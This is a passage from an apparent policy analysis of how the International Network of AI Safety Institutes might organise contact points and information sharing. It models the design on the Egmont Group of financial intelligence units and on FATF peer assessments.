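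The EU's commitments are protected by the most effective vetoes, although its AI Office is a single agency. Weakening the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. They can still agree to weaken it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. But that proposal was public and could be debated before it took effect, whereas foreign partners learned of the White House's hold on British testing from a newspaper.

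INESIA has not yet been through a change of French president. Macron cannot run again in 2027, and his successor will inherit both the institute and the Paris Call.

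## Can one contact point be combined with several expert bodies?

A networked institute could give foreign partners a single contact point while its members provide the expertise. Countries have used a similar arrangement against money laundering for decades. Each has a *financial intelligence unit*, a national office that collects reports of suspicious payments from banks and deals with its counterparts abroad. The police forces, tax offices and regulators that work with the unit differ from country to country.

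### One unit for each country

About a dozen financial intelligence units first met in 1995 at the Egmont-Arenberg Palace in Brussels and formed the Egmont Group. The group now has 182 members, according to its *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026).

The Egmont Group of financial intelligence units allows only one agency per country or self-governing territory to serve as the contact point. Its *Interpretive Note Concerning the Egmont Definition of a Financial Intelligence Unit* bases this rule on the group's focus on international cooperation and applies it to federal countries too. The United States therefore has one financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, even though it has several bank regulators.

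Governments can still choose what kind of body their financial intelligence unit is. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. Under its standard on these units, which its Caribbean counterpart reproduces in CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, a country may place its unit inside another authority if the unit's core work stays separate. The unit must be free to decide what to analyse and pass on, and to make its own arrangements with foreign units.

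Suppose a bank notices that a small bakery has received €400,000 from abroad in a month. The bank must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, which can ask for more records and compare them with police and tax files. The unit also asks its counterpart in the sending country, which searches the files there and replies, so the first unit doesn't have to find out which foreign office has the information.

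#### What a unit may pass abroad

Members of the Egmont Group must follow its *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). A unit should not refuse a foreign unit's request because of bank secrecy, and a civilian unit should not refuse because the foreign unit is part of the police. The EU's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, because its information-sharing provision may exclude institutes that are not regulators.

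A unit may refuse if the other side cannot protect the information or does not help in return, but it must give reasons. The principles encourage at least a partial or negative reply within 30 business days.

The receiving unit may use the information only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on. But if it named the police in its request, for example, and the sender did not object in its reply, the unit may assume that it can give the police the information. If other domestic authorities can search the unit's database, it must store foreign files so that those authorities see only what the sender has allowed. This last rule would suit a networked institute particularly well, because a British file sent to France's INESIA could stay with one member until Britain agreed to let the others read it.

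#### How well it works

Most countries set up their financial intelligence unit correctly, but many get little benefit from it. The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism* (2025) compares the official assessments of 23 jurisdictions, most of them in Europe. Assessors found that 21 fully or largely met the standard for the unit itself. They rated 15 substantial or high for international cooperation, but only six for their use of financial intelligence.

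Only Britain and Georgia fell short on the unit, yet both got good marks for cooperation. Those marks also cover courts and police, so they do not measure how well the units worked. They do suggest that a country can cooperate well even if its unit falls short.

In jurisdictions with moderate marks for cooperation, replies were often late because the unit was waiting for a bank or another domestic authority. Only San Marino received the top mark, and it could reply within days. It has about 34,000 people, so its unit probably has few other offices to wait for.

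FATF (2022) found a similar gap between law and practice across 120 jurisdictions. Among FATF members, 97% had adequate rules for direct cooperation between agencies, and 86% cooperated effectively overall. Among the other jurisdictions, 81% had adequate rules, but 42% cooperated effectively. FATF members generally have large economies, so money and trained staff may explain much of the difference.

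The same study looked at informal cooperation in 59 assessments. Assessors viewed the financial intelligence units positively in 59% of them and negatively in 17%. For police and other law enforcement agencies, the figures were 59% and 5%, although no FATF rule limits a country to one police force. The comparison is rough because assessors often lacked good data on informal contacts, but it does not suggest that having one unit per country improved cooperation. Nearly every country now has a unit, so there are hardly any without one to compare.

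### Proposals for the Network

The Network of AI safety institutes needs its own hub as well as clear contacts in each country. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested three levels of membership in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, one of several proposals made before the Network's first meeting. Countries with working institutes would be core members, with votes and access to all shared resources. Countries at an earlier stage would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other organisations could be observers.

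Their proposal also suggested that members who did not want the Chinese government to take part could invite individual Chinese bodies as observers. This would be easier with a networked institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, could join one project without committing CnAISDA's other members.

They also proposed a small secretariat with permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating ones. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, similarly recommended giving the most say to the members who contributed most. It suggested meeting about every six months and possibly requiring new members to show enough expertise.

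*Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, compared three kinds of secretariat. A rotating secretariat would prevent any country from dominating but would lose experience at each handover. A permanent secretariat in a single country would be more stable but could look biased. An international organisation such as the OECD could offer legitimacy and steady funding, but it might be slow and make companies less willing to share their models.

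The Network has adopted some of these ideas. Britain's role as Network Coordinator most resembles a secretariat based in one country, though a coordinator may do less than a secretariat. Since July 2025, members have met about as often as CSIS suggested. Their joint exercises have worked much like temporary working groups, with different members leading separate parts.

The Network has no publicly known membership levels, formal voting rights, shared budget or entry test. Kenya, which has no institute, is a member on the same non-binding terms as Britain. The Network has kept its original ten members, so it has not yet had to decide how to assess new members.

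Permanent seats might have worked badly. A seat would not have obliged the United States to take part in the 2025 agent test, and being coordinator did not protect Britain's access to American models in 2026. *Safer together* had warned that political shifts could hurt institutes that rely on each other for critical safety work.

### The AI Act's contact points

The EU's AI Act already combines one contact point with several expert bodies in each country. Article 70 requires every member state to name one of its market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, as its single point of contact. The Commission publishes a list of these contacts.

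In September 2025 the French government proposed giving this role to the DGCCRF, its consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate. Other authorities would supervise AI in their own fields, with technical support from ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's four members.

The Act does not give the contact point authority over the other bodies, and it leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the EU AI Office. A foreign institute with a question about a French company's newest model would therefore gain little from writing to the DGCCRF. It might instead contact INESIA about the science, ANSSI about a software vulnerability or the AI Office about enforcement. Even if each law has a single contact point, a foreign partner can still need several contacts in one country.

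### What would carry over from financial crime?

#### A test before joining

The Egmont Group checks an applicant's powers before admitting it, as IOSCO does with securities regulators. It says existing members sponsor the applicant, visit it and write a confidential report on its legal powers and operations. The group's *Support and Compliance Process* (2021) rules out admitting a unit that lacks an adequate legal basis or refuses to cooperate.

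Membership also requires independence. The charter that the Egmont Group (2025) revised in November lists 18 requirements. A unit must decide which requests to answer, control its own data and be able to sign agreements with foreign units. A government may dismiss the unit's head only for poor performance or a breach of duty. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply with the new provisions.

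US CAISI would probably have failed this test, since the White House dismissed its head over his previous job. UK AISI might struggle too, because its directors would probably need ministers' approval to release a confidential result. A Network that applied the full list could therefore lose its most experienced testers. A more practical rule would require independence only of institutes that want confidential files, and leave joint tests of public models open to everyone.

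#### Published assessments by peers

The FATF's members and regional bodies assess each country and publish the results, rating its laws separately from how well they work. In February 2026 the members adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore and planned to publish them after a further check for quality and consistency (FATF, 2026).

AI safety institutes could do something similar without revealing secrets. Each could report how long its partners took to answer, how often they refused and whether they explained why. These reports would also help test whether networked institutes are slower, because nobody outside the institutes can currently count their requests and refusals.

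A poor assessment would carry less weight in the Network than in the FATF, however. The FATF can place a country under increased monitoring, as it did with Bosnia and Herzegovina in June 2026, even though assessors had rated that country's financial intelligence unit fully compliant with the standard. The Network has no comparable sanction, and a member that disliked its grade could stop taking part.

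#### A standard request

Under Egmont's principles, a request should state the facts of the case, the link to the country receiving it, the purpose and any need for urgency. A request between AI safety institutes could state the exact model, the test result that caused concern, everyone who would see the reply and whether the developer had agreed. A shared request form is the easiest feature to copy because it needs no enforcement.

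The deadline would have to be shorter than Egmont's usual 30 business days, because the American framework allows the government 30 days to test a model before other partners receive it. A foreign institute that waited 30 business days for a reply could easily miss the chance to test the model before release.

### What a hub cannot do

Financial intelligence units have information to exchange because the law requires banks to report suspicious payments. A single contact point would make it easier to request information from an AI safety institute, but it would not give the institute more information to share.

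The information also usually belongs to a company, and unlike a suspected money launderer, a developer often has a say in whether one body shares it with another. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing such material across the whole Network, partly because companies may want to decide who sees it. They added that companies probably cooperated with the British and American institutes because these companies operated in those countries, and that the Network had no similar leverage.

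A hub's value also depends on its power over its member bodies. Even financial intelligence units, which have legal rights of access, often reply late because other offices are slow. A hub that cannot require its members to answer will mostly forward requests.

| Design | What the hub can do | Closest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point only | Forward requests and chase replies | The AI Act's contact points, on matters outside their own field | Any expert body can delay or refuse |
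| Contact point with a default | Answer if no member objects by a deadline | Egmont's rule that units may assume consent to onward use | A member may miss a danger or object just to gain time |
| Hub with its own staff and access | Search members' files and decide on the reply | A financial intelligence unit | Costs more, and members must give up some control |

Counting silence after a deadline as consent could help a good deal without a new agency. In the earlier example, five bodies that each approved 90% of requests would all approve 59% of the time. If half of each body's failures to approve were missed deadlines, this default would raise each body's approval rate to 95% and the chance that all five approve to 77% (0.95⁵). But an overworked security agency might miss a request it should have refused, so the default should apply only to less sensitive material, such as results for models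 already on sale.

A hub on the Egmont model would go much further. Egmont wants a unit inside a larger body to have its own premises and servers, and staff whom nobody outside the unit can reassign. If France gave INESIA such a hub, it would in effect create a small single agency inside the network. The four members could still do most of the testing, but they would have to let the hub see and release their results.

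Japan's institute has a single secretariat and may already be close to this arrangement. It is unclear whether the secretariat can make a participating ministry hand over a file, the power that would probably matter most to a foreign partner.
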